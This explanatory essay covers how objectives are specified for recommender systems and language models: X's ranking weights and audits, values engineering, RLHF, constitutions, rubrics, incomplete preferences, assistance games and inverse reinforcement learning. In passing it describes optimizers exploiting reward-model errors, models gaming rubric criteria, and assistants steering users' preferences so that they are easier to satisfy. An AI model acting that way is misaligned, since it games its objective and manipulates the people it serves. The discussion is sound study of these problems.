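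Changing the weights may not be enough, however. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, aiming to narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to sources of low and high credibility. Changing the weights had little effect on the gap or widened it. They attribute this to the way the algorithm adds up predicted engagement, which lets enough predicted likes make up for a lack of replies. They propose scaling down a post's score unless its predicted replies and quotes pass a threshold. In the simulation, this shifted exposure away from low-credibility posts with no loss of engagement. This uses replies as a sign of thought, though people also reply in anger. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which posts at odds with users' own values were more likely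 to be amplified.

### What outsiders can check

When Twitter released its code in 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the most important part of the release was the formula for ranking posts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, he uses the formula to work out that the ranking did not reward posts for making people pause as they scroll, which he considers good. It also put a heavy negative weight on the chance that a user would click "not interested", so people could improve their feeds by using that button. Twitter had to publish the formula separately because it adjusted the weights too often to keep them in the code.

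X released a new version of its code in 2025 without the ranking weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 points where the running system depends on something missing from the release. One was the set of 30 ranking weights, which all default to zero in the public code. An auditor could therefore list the reactions that X predicts but could not tell which ones it rewards.

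The audit also found that parts of the objective were no longer visible. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts from paying "Blue" subscribers by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone could read those numbers and object to them. By 2025 the explicit boosts no longer ran, but subscriber status was one of the inputs to the ranking model, which may raise or lower a post's score by an undisclosed amount. X had also begun to use its language model, Grok, to label posts as "spam", "slop" or "low quality", and the release does not define these terms. Stating an objective helps an auditor much less when a private model determines what its key terms mean.

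In August 2026 X published the weights and much more of its code, and a vice president said its engineers would consider changes that outsiders submitted, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Published weights go out of date quickly. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows each release, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" has risen from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

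Law can force platforms to disclose some of this. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. For services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, regulators can demand an explanation of the system's logic, and approved researchers can request non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their 13 gaps as a list of what to request.

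### Values engineering

Clicks and replies are easy to count, but a company that wants less clickbait or more constructive conversation must first turn those goals into numbers. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) collected cases in which companies had done this. They found a common routine, which they call *values engineering*. Hadfield-Menell is one of the five authors, so the paper comes partly from the same research group as CIRL.

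The process begins with *identification*. Early recommenders favoured the items people were most likely to click on, which rewarded sensational titles. Designers noticed the problem and settled on a definition of clickbait.

The next step is *operationalization*, finding a procedure that detects the thing defined. Yahoo and Facebook tried simple measures, such as how long a reader stayed on a page before returning to the feed, but these could not capture even a fairly uncontroversial idea like clickbait. Most large systems now use a classifier trained to predict labels that people are paid to give to examples, which works better. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues attribute the improvement to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

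In the last phase, *adjustment*, engineers can add the classifier's output to the training objective, refuse to launch product changes that make the measured problem worse, or move individual items up or down as the system serves them. In the example above, suppose a classifier gives the jibe a 40% chance of being bait and the photo 2%, and engineers subtract half that probability from each score. The photo now scores 0.325 and the jibe 0.25, so the photo ranks higher. The reply weight stays at 13.5, which protects posts that start real conversations.

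In 2017 and 2018, Facebook followed the routine for a more ambitious value. Its managers wanted the News Feed to serve users' well-being, and research suggested that talking to friends is better for people than scrolling past their posts. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content had been most meaningful to them, trained a model to predict "meaningful social interactions", and added its predictions to the ranking. The panel supplied the training data, but Facebook's managers had already chosen the goal and the proxy. The company published no evaluation of the effect on well-being, and Partnership on AI calls the missing evaluation the project's biggest weakness.

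Stray's post proposes a version that would correct this. A team would choose a well-being measure, ideally an established one, and ideally with the help of the people affected. It would then find a proxy that it can calculate for the system's possible outputs, and judge its own work by that proxy before anyone writes it into code. Someone has to keep checking whether the measure is still appropriate, because people learn to game it and circumstances change. For instance, a measure of income stability for delivery drivers may stop being the right target once their incomes are stable. Partnership on AI's wider project, also called "What Are You Optimizing For?", set out to document the metrics that companies use and make human-centred ones a normal part of AI engineering.

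### Too slow, and with too few people involved

Stray and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in values engineering. Companies handle problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and a repair can cause a problem that is harder to measure. Optimizing for time spent in the app instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Each repair takes months or years because it needs user research, labelled data and a trained model, while a large platform serves billions of people in millions of communities. The problems that get attention are the ones that designers and their friends notice, and designers also decide what counts as a problem. Classifiers also make errors, such as misreading what people say in ways that depend on race and gender.

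The paper proposes four directions for improvement, one of which is better measures of alignment. Governments already measure well-being by combining survey answers with statistics, and a standard from the engineering body IEEE collects measures suited to AI. Recommender researchers have many metrics but don't agree on which ones measure whether a system serves people well in a given field. Shared tests would let companies compare their systems.

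*Participatory design* would involve people before the harm occurs. The paper's example is a service that matches donated food with volunteer drivers. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own views on how to trade efficiency against fairness. For each decision, the models ranked the options, and a points system combined the rankings. The researchers reported a fairer distribution of food, and participants saw the new method as fairer. Deciding who should vote would be much harder on a global platform, and combining the votes of people who disagree is a separate problem.

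The third direction, *interactive value learning*, borrows from research on machines that learn their objectives. A recommender could keep asking users what they want, rather than rely on occasional surveys, and treat its metrics as evidence, as inverse reward design does. The fourth, *informed judgement*, would give more weight to what people think on reflection. A company could show a user a summary of the past month's recommendations, give her time to think, and ask how well they fit her goals. Many people say they watch more television than they would endorse in hindsight, which a system cannot learn from viewing time alone.

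Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since built a system that lets users control the weights, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. It uses 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each value. Users set the weights themselves, or the software derives them from a questionnaire, and the software then reorders their X feeds to match. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, users could generally tell the new feed from the original without labels, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. The average rank correlation between the two orders was 0.06, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The experiments show that users' settings visibly change the feed, but not that users are better off a month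 later.

### A wider synthesis

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) treats measurement, design and policy together. Employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC helped write the 2022 preprint. The paper is useful mainly for its account of how a company changes a recommender in practice.

Its central example is a news service that wants to show readers more political perspectives. The service's team first looks for unintended effects, since exposure to opposing views sometimes makes people reject them. It writes a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and trains a model on their answers. The team then chooses a design, builds it and tests it on small groups of users. If diversity rises but engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether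 to accept the trade-off. If they accept it, the team needs a *guardrail*, a limit on how far later product changes may reduce diversity, or other teams may undo the improvement without noticing. Finally, the team keeps surveying readers, because a recommender that shows diverse articles may not make anyone more tolerant.

Stray, Halevy and colleagues write about values as well as harms because a rule against false news does not determine which of the many true stories a recommender should put first. The recommender still has to rank those stories, so a company that stops optimizing for engagement must decide what to optimize instead. The researchers leave open several problems, including finding controls that people will use, getting feedback that does not come from behaviour, and optimizing for long-term outcomes.

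### RLHF: a learned objective

Nobody can list the clicks and replies that show a chatbot's answer is good, so companies use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As in values engineering, people label examples, a model learns to predict the labels, and engineers optimize for the predicted labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. A person compared about 900 pairs of short clips in under an hour, without having to define a backflip.

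The usual link between comparisons and scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

This is the noisily rational model of choice applied to two options. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73% probability and one that leads by two has 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference in scores, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change them. Engineers fit the *reward model*, a neural network that produces r, by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

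Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set out the full procedure for language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of a model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

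The last stage does not maximize the score alone. It maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave an answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the new model gives it 1 in 10, the logarithm is log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the answer loses 0.46 points. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers close to those of the starting model and may be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones, which a strong optimizer will find.

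The best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Like the reply weight at X, β is a single number that an engineer chooses, and it can greatly change the product.

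RLHF learns its objective from people, but it does not meet Russell's second principle. Once the reward model is fitted, training treats its scores as correct, and the finished chatbot does not use them to work out what a particular user wants. Companies correct errors by collecting more comparisons and training again. RLHF also loses much of the appeal of explicit objectives, because a reward model has no weight for honesty that a critic could look up, and it combines all its raters' judgements into one score.

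### Written principles and rubrics

Laboratories have returned to stating part of the objective in words. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmfulness with those of a language model. Given a written principle and two answers, the model picked the answer that better fitted the principle. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. They could change what counted as harmful by editing a principle and generating new comparisons, without retraining human raters.

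Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The constitution mostly gives reasons and relies on Claude's judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. Anyone can read and criticize it, but readers can't tell from the text how much a given paragraph affects a given ranking. The public has the opposite problem with the Grok labels at X, because it can see where a label takes effect but not what the label means.

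*Rubrics* are more specific. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, train models against a checklist for each prompt. One version of their reward is

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

where c is 1 if a language model acting as judge finds that the answer meets a criterion, and 0 if not. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 1 point for advising emergency care, 0.7 for explaining possible causes and 0.3 for being brief. A short answer that sends the user to hospital without explaining why earns 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. A short answer that explains the causes and leaves out the hospital earns 0.5. This is the ranking formula again, with criteria in place of clicks, and a doctor who thinks 0.5 is far too generous can say which weight to change.

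*HealthBench* (2025), which OpenAI built with the help of 262 physicians, tests models' answers to medical questions against more than 48,000 doctor-written criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The test measures models without training them, but the same kind of checklist can also be used for training.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics to train its Kimi K2 model, according to its 2025 technical report. The model compared its own answers using general criteria such as clarity, along with rules against tricks that could win undeserved points. One rule forbade opening with praise for the user or the question, and another forbade explaining why the answer was good. The researchers warned that their rubrics might favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or subjective.

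## The view that human values do not fit in a single objective

Some critics think that, for many human values, there is no correct way to score each outcome with a single number, whether an engineer writes the objective or a machine learns it. A doctor can argue over the weights in a rubric, and an assistant in a CIRL game can revise its estimate of θ, but in both cases the system still acts on one number per outcome.

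Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the broadest case that human values do not fit in a single objective. They call the approach they oppose *preferentist* and break it into four assumptions: that people roughly maximize a utility function representing their preferences; that rational agents, including machines, should maximize expected utility; that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that a machine serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together. They argue that most work on alignment relies on at least two of these. They cover many topics briefly and say they are proposing a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim. The problem of adding up the preferences of people who disagree is separate from their other objections, which would apply even to a machine with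 a single owner.

### What a preference leaves out

In decision theory, a preference is only an ordering of two options. Suppose an assistant learns that its owner prefers the train to the plane when she visits her sister. She might be afraid of flying, worried about emissions, or fond of reading on trains. All three reasons produce the same preference, but they call for different advice if a friend offers to sell her a cheap car. An assistant that stores only the preference has no basis for choosing which advice to give.

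Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to model the values, such as health, honesty or beauty, behind people's preferences. They describe a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value that matters, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then acts.

A defender of utility functions can treat each value as a feature with a weight, as inverse reward design does with grass and dirt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that helpfulness is much harder to observe than grass, because judging it means working out what someone was trying to do and whether an action contributed. That makes helpfulness hard to compute, but a language model that grades answers against a rubric already does something similar. Weighing the values is a bigger obstacle, because a utility function converts them all into a common unit, which people sometimes can't do.

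### Choices with no best option

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. Philosophers call this a *preferential gap*.

The usual test for a gap is to improve one option slightly. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly better salary at home would make staying the better choice, so if she still can't say which is better, they were not equal. The scores below are invented.

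| Option | Freedom | Security | Single score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Stay with a raise | 8 | 3.5 | 5.75 |
| Emigrate | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

No single utility function u can represent her preferences. If one did, she would prefer an option exactly when its u was higher. She prefers neither staying nor emigrating, so

u(stay) = u(emigrate)

She does prefer staying with a raise to staying without one, so

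u(stay with a raise) > u(stay) = u(emigrate)

She would then have to prefer staying with a raise to emigrating, and she doesn't. Changing the weights in the table doesn't help, because with any weight on freedom other than one half, either staying or emigrating already scores higher before anyone offers a raise.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) identifies *negative transitivity* as a property of preferences that come from a single utility function. If someone with such preferences prefers x to y, then for any third option z they prefer x to z, or z to y, or both. Someone violates this property if they prefer staying with a raise (x) to staying without one (y), but have no preference between emigrating (z) and either of them.

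Her preferences do fit a pair of utility functions, one for freedom and one for security, with the rule that she prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. By this rule, she prefers staying with a raise to staying without one, but she prefers neither to emigrating.

A failed small-improvement test can have another cause. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, considers someone who has a single utility function but can't tell close options apart, so she prefers an option only when its utility is higher by more than some threshold. The two explanations differ when the improvement is large. Enough extra security abroad will persuade her to go if she has trouble telling the options apart, but if she has two separate scales, no amount will make emigrating better by the rule above, because it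 still offers less freedom.

The standard argument that people with preferential gaps are irrational is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off. Suppose someone has the offer of a raise at home. She swaps it for emigrating, which she doesn't consider worse, and then swaps emigrating for staying without the raise, which she doesn't consider worse than emigrating. She has lost the raise and gained nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a solution that Thornley described in 2023, which is to refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the raise, she refuses to stay without it, so she never makes the second trade. This rule requires her to remember what she has turned down and makes her choices depend on it, but it doesn't require her to rank freedom against security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many decision theorists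 don't think rationality requires complete preferences, and that experiments have found incomplete preferences in real people.

### Putting gaps into an assistance game

Preference data usually doesn't show these gaps, because the people who compare answers for RLHF generally have to pick one, even when neither seems better. Benavoli and colleagues work out what an assistant learns from such forced choices. In their model, a person under pressure to choose combines her two utilities with weights w and 1 − w, but w varies from one occasion to the next.

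Suppose her weight on freedom, w, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. She will choose staying over emigrating half the time. With the raise, she will stay whenever w is above about 0.478, which is 61% of the time. Her choices vary because she hasn't resolved a conflict, not because she makes mistakes. An assistant that assumes a single utility function will nonetheless conclude that she slightly prefers staying with the raise and chooses emigration by mistake the other 39% of the time.

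The apparent noise also has a pattern. In Benavoli and colleagues' approximation, its size for a choice between x and y is proportional to

|[ν₁(x) − ν₁(y)] − [ν₂(x) − ν₂(y)]|

where ν₁ and ν₂ are her two utilities. For staying against emigrating, this is |6 − (−6)| = 12. For staying with a raise against staying without one, it is 0.5, and in that case she never picks the worse option, because the raise wins at any weight. The noisily rational model in the usual form of RLHF has one setting for how error-prone a person is, so it can't capture someone who is perfectly reliable on one question and close to random on another.

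Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that neither option is better, and having the assistant learn several utility functions from the answers. In a simulation with two hidden utilities, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover both, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the choices. The researchers had set the number of utilities to two in advance, which nobody could do with confidence for a real person.

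Benavoli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that one precise utility function can describe a person. They keep the rest of the framework, including an assistant that learns by Bayesian methods and tries to satisfy human preferences. In their version of the assistance game, payoffs are lists of numbers, and the assistant can rank two actions only when one dominates the other. Otherwise it stays undecided and does nothing. That suits someone thinking about emigrating, because the decision is hers anyway.

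### Preferences that change

An assistant that helps someone for years also has to deal with changes in what she wants. Some changes come from learning. If she stops ordering oysters after a bout of food poisoning, the assistant can aim for what she would want if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. But people also change by taking up a new way of life or getting used to poor conditions, and in those cases neither set of preferences is better informed than the other. An assistant that serves her current preferences may also change them, possibly in ways that make them easier to satisfy.

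The obvious repair, a separate reward for each context, can still give the assistant an incentive to influence which context a person chooses. Suppose a tutoring program gets a point for every problem it helps a student solve, in whatever subject she picks. In an hour, it can help her solve ten arithmetic problems but only two geometry proofs. The reward works well enough within either subject, but if the program tries to maximize its total points over a term, it gains by persuading her to pick arithmetic.

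Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by making the program's preferences incomplete. It would compare two possible terms only if the student makes the same requests at the same times in both. It could not then compare a term of arithmetic with a term of geometry, so it would have no incentive to steer her towards either. They say it remains unclear how to build this at scale, and they accept that uncertainty about the utility function might also prevent such steering. In a CIRL game, for example, an assistant that shares the student's reward gains nothing by steering her towards arithmetic if she wants to learn geometry.

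Their criticism does not rule out ordinary reward functions for narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries usually knows how much more she will pay for better quality, and someone planning a trip can trade time against comfort. If a program with a limited task and running time optimizes such a reward, an error in the reward should do only local damage.

### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards that fit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. It should learn its user's preferences as part of doing that job well. A good assistant does not claim to be certain about what its user values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It leaves her free to change her values and does not manipulate them. It also respects other people, so if she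 asks for help hurting someone, it may try to talk her out of it or refuse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already trains models on standards rather than on raters' desires. A rater who judges which answer is more truthful or follows the instructions better is applying a standard, and she may not pick the answer she would enjoy most. The reward model therefore learns an approximation of the standard. On this reading, a published constitution for a chatbot is closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want than a model of each user's desires would be, and this view is closer to written objectives than the title of their paper suggests. They admit that they can't say definitively what the standards for a good assistant are.

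### The vase

According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), a machine could find such standards where human employees do. Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the pay for every action in every situation, and nobody can write one. The parties don't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court fill it when more is known. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard a misspecified reward as routine and largely unavoidable.

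The main example is a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. It learned the task in an empty room, but now a vase stands in its path. Suppose it can move 60 boxes in an hour by going through the vase, or 50 by going around it. If each box is worth one point, the robot goes through the vase, because that scores 60 points instead of 50.

A human carrier on the same terms will walk round the vase, though her contract has no clause about vases. She knows that the owner may charge her for the damage or fire her, that other people may hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed. If all this is as bad for her as losing the pay for 30 boxes, going through is worth 60 − 30 = 30 to her, and going round is worth 50. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. They also protect the carrier, because no reasonable person would expect her to finish the job if the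 owner locks her out.

A designer could add a penalty of 30 points for broken vases, but the right penalty depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine two cases. In one, the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase, so the carrier should go straight through. In the other, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A robot with a fixed penalty would get one of these cases wrong. A cautious robot using inverse reward design might also get one wrong, because it has no evidence about vases from its training and would go round the vase even in the emergency.

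Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that loading a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful in a given situation, and that count that judgement as a loss. People acquire this ability early, and children between two and three years old already understand that a rule can apply in one context but not in another. The researchers treat learning norms as separate from learning preferences, because a norm is a pattern in the behaviour of a group. A carrier prefers to walk round the vase partly because of how she expects others to react.

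Their proposal adds a term to the reward function, and the robot still maximizes a number: the points for its boxes minus the expected loss from other people's disapproval. The robot also learns the community's bad norms along with its good ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that many social norms are oppressive. A machine that only predicts what people will punish can't distinguish a norm against breaking vases from a norm against letting women work.

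### Doubting that there is a utility function

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies the criticism to assistance games. The assistant may be unsure which utility function its owner has, but it still assumes she has one. Every value of θ in a CIRL game stands for a reward function, so the possibility that she has none gets a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so nothing she does will make the assistant consider that possibility.

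Spizzirri argues that human values may not fit in a single objective, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he is right, a moderation system that must balance free expression against users' safety has no correct weights to discover. Written principles have the same problem. An instruction to be helpful and harmless names two values that can conflict, and the model must still prioritize one in each case.

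Spizzirri combines this with two other arguments. The first is David Hume's point that facts about what people do never establish what they *ought* to do. This is true, but it doesn't by itself show that machines will fail where people succeed, because a human assistant also has only her employer's words and behaviour to go on. The second is that powerful systems change the world their objectives were written for. For example, a designer might reward "transparency", meaning clear explanations, before any system can produce clear explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Once systems can do this, the objective can't distinguish those explanations from accurate ones.

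In Spizzirri's account, a system falls into the trap when its objective stops changing in response to the process it governs. He doesn't think regular repairs like those platforms make avoid the trap, because the system optimizes a fixed target between updates. He considers fixed objectives adequate for limited tools that people monitor, but thinks more autonomous systems need values that keep developing through interaction. He leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

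### What θ can represent, and what a machine must still decide

Defenders of assistance games can reply that designers choose what θ stands for. If the state of the world includes the owner's promise to visit her sister on Tuesday, the reward can depend on whether she keeps it. It can also depend on which norms apply in the room with the vase. To allow for preferential gaps, a designer could let some values of θ each stand for a pair of utility functions, much as Benavoli and colleagues do. The assistant would then no longer rule out the owner who can't decide whether to emigrate. Spizzirri's point about zero probability is therefore an objection to a particular list of hypotheses, which designers can lengthen. But CIRL's reduction to a single planner relies on finding the policies with the highest expected reward, and when the reward is a list of numbers, there may be many policies that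 no other policy beats and no single highest reward.

The other reply is that a machine has to do something. Spizzirri himself uses this point against systems that track several objectives separately. When such a system acts, it must apply some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical. A moderator can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, since a post that nobody removes stays up.

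Any single decision can look as if it came from assigning weights to values. If the woman in the table emigrates, she has acted as if her weight on freedom were below one half. A critic can fairly reply that this commits her to nothing, and that she could have stayed without being wrong. That reply is less convincing for software that makes the same kind of choice millions of times, because its decisions add up to a policy about how much of one value to give up for another, whether or not anyone wrote that policy down.

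Giving one value absolute priority doesn't avoid the trade-off. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might never drive to fetch a coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, treats θ as an institution's uncertain weights on different values and keeps its constraints separate, so that a system may consider only policies whose estimated risk of breaking a constraint is below a limit. Someone still has to set that limit, and Duffey points out that any such guardrail trades false alarms against rare catastrophes. If the box-carrying robot must keep its chance of hitting the vase below 1%, it might manage 50 boxes an hour. At 0.1% it might manage 25, which may be too few if patients are waiting for the equipment.

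## Whether behaviour reveals what people value

Even if a single reward function represents everything a person values, a machine that serves her still has to find out which one, mostly from her behaviour. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*. Ranking systems rely on them when they treat a long visit as a sign of a satisfied user, and assistants that use inverse reinforcement learning rely on them too. But any behaviour fits many reward functions, and watching for longer does not always narrow them down.

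### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Suppose an assistant knows what the owner of the two-square flat would do in every state, and the owner never makes a mistake. The table gives the value of two policies under four reward functions, with a discount factor of 0.9 as before.

| Reward at each step | Clean both squares, then wait | Suck and dump on A forever |
|---|---|---|
| One point per clean square | 18.1 | 5.3 |
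| Two points per clean square | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| One point per clean square, plus one point whatever happens | 28.1 | 15.3 |
| One point whatever happens | 10 | 10 |

Tidying is the best policy under the first three rewards, so the owner's tidying cannot show which of them is hers. This ambiguity is harmless, because an assistant that maximizes any of the three will tidy too. The constant reward in the last row also fits her behaviour, but an assistant that adopted it would have no reason to tidy. Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule excludes the constant reward, but the rule is an assumption about people, and the owner's tidying is not evidence for it.

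### A planner as well as a reward

If people never made mistakes, an assistant could rule out more candidates by watching them in different situations, such as a flat where B has a permanent stain. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that some environments are ideal for learning a person's reward when she always responds optimally.

People do make mistakes, so the assistant has to infer how they choose as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between the two a *planner*. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns behaviour π:

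p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of a person's good sense and biases. An observer sees only her policy π and has to infer both p and her reward function R from it. If a woman at a buffet always takes cake and leaves the fruit, at least four pairs of p and R explain her behaviour.

| Account of her | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Her planner | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
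| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lower reward | Fruit |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the rewards are | Either |
| Impulsive | 0 | 1 | Take whatever is sweetest | Fruit |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. They assume that the observer can already predict the person perfectly, so it would learn nothing from further observation. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever an assistant does in this position, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

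When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The shortest program for any pair that fits the woman's behaviour can generate that behaviour, and a few extra lines turn the behaviour into the account on which she has no preferences. A few different lines give the rational account, by awarding one point for whatever she does. Both accounts are therefore almost as short as the shortest one possible. The anti-rational account adds only two minus signs to the rational one, one on the reward and one on the planner. Adding the same two signs to the impulsive account gives one of about the same length in which she wants the opposite, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a sensible reading of her from its reverse.

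Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of what people value is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include facts about bias. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proof about short programs also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is one character long.

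Yet people judge one another's wishes and weaknesses every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not get from observation alone. A designer has to supply such assumptions to a machine, and every working method includes some, such as the noisily rational model. Improving an algorithm's predictions cannot test these assumptions, because all four accounts in the table make the same prediction, that the person will choose cake.

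### Which mistakes about people do harm

Designers must assume something about how behaviour relates to values, so they need to know which wrong assumptions would still let them infer those values adequately. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this question for the standard models of behaviour.

In the noisily rational model, a number β sets how reliably a person picks better options. An algorithm that assumes the wrong β gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks every policy correctly, because someone with β = 2 and a reward of one point chooses with the same probabilities as someone with β = 1 and a reward of two points.

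The exact pattern of the person's errors matters little if the assistant only needs to find the best policy. As long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, and sometimes takes each of the others, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will learn a reward that gives the correct best policy, though it may rank the other policies wrongly. The impulsive woman at the buffet fails this condition because her most frequent choice is the one she would rather not make. By contrast, an algorithm that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error by Skalse and Abate's standard.

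The discount factor causes more trouble. Suppose a man can go straight home from work or stop at the gym first, and he goes home. Going straight home is worth one point to him and the detour is worth nothing. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could also infer that the gym costs him 90 points and that the trip home from the gym earns him 100, because

−90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0

and the detour is still worth nothing. But if his real discount factor is 0.95, the same reward function values the detour at −90 + 95 = 5 points, which beats going straight home. The inferred reward fits his behaviour perfectly under the wrong discount factor and sends him to the gym under the right one.

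The loss and the later gain cancel out at only one discount factor. His behaviour doesn't limit how large they can be, so a tiny error in the discount factor can have a large effect. If his real discount factor is 0.901 instead of 0.9, losing 9,000 points and gaining 10,000 one step later makes the detour worth 10 points instead of zero.

An error about how the world works causes a similar problem. Suppose a commuter walks instead of waiting for a bus, and an algorithm assumes the bus comes half the time. It can infer that waiting would gain the commuter 100 points if the bus came and lose 100 if it didn't, which averages to zero. If the bus actually comes 60% of the time, the same reward makes waiting worth 20 points on average.

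In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that nothing guarantees this. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. Under the usual models of behaviour, if there is any error in the discount factor or the model of the environment, however small, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is no longer guaranteed to be below 0.5. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment in which actions make no difference.

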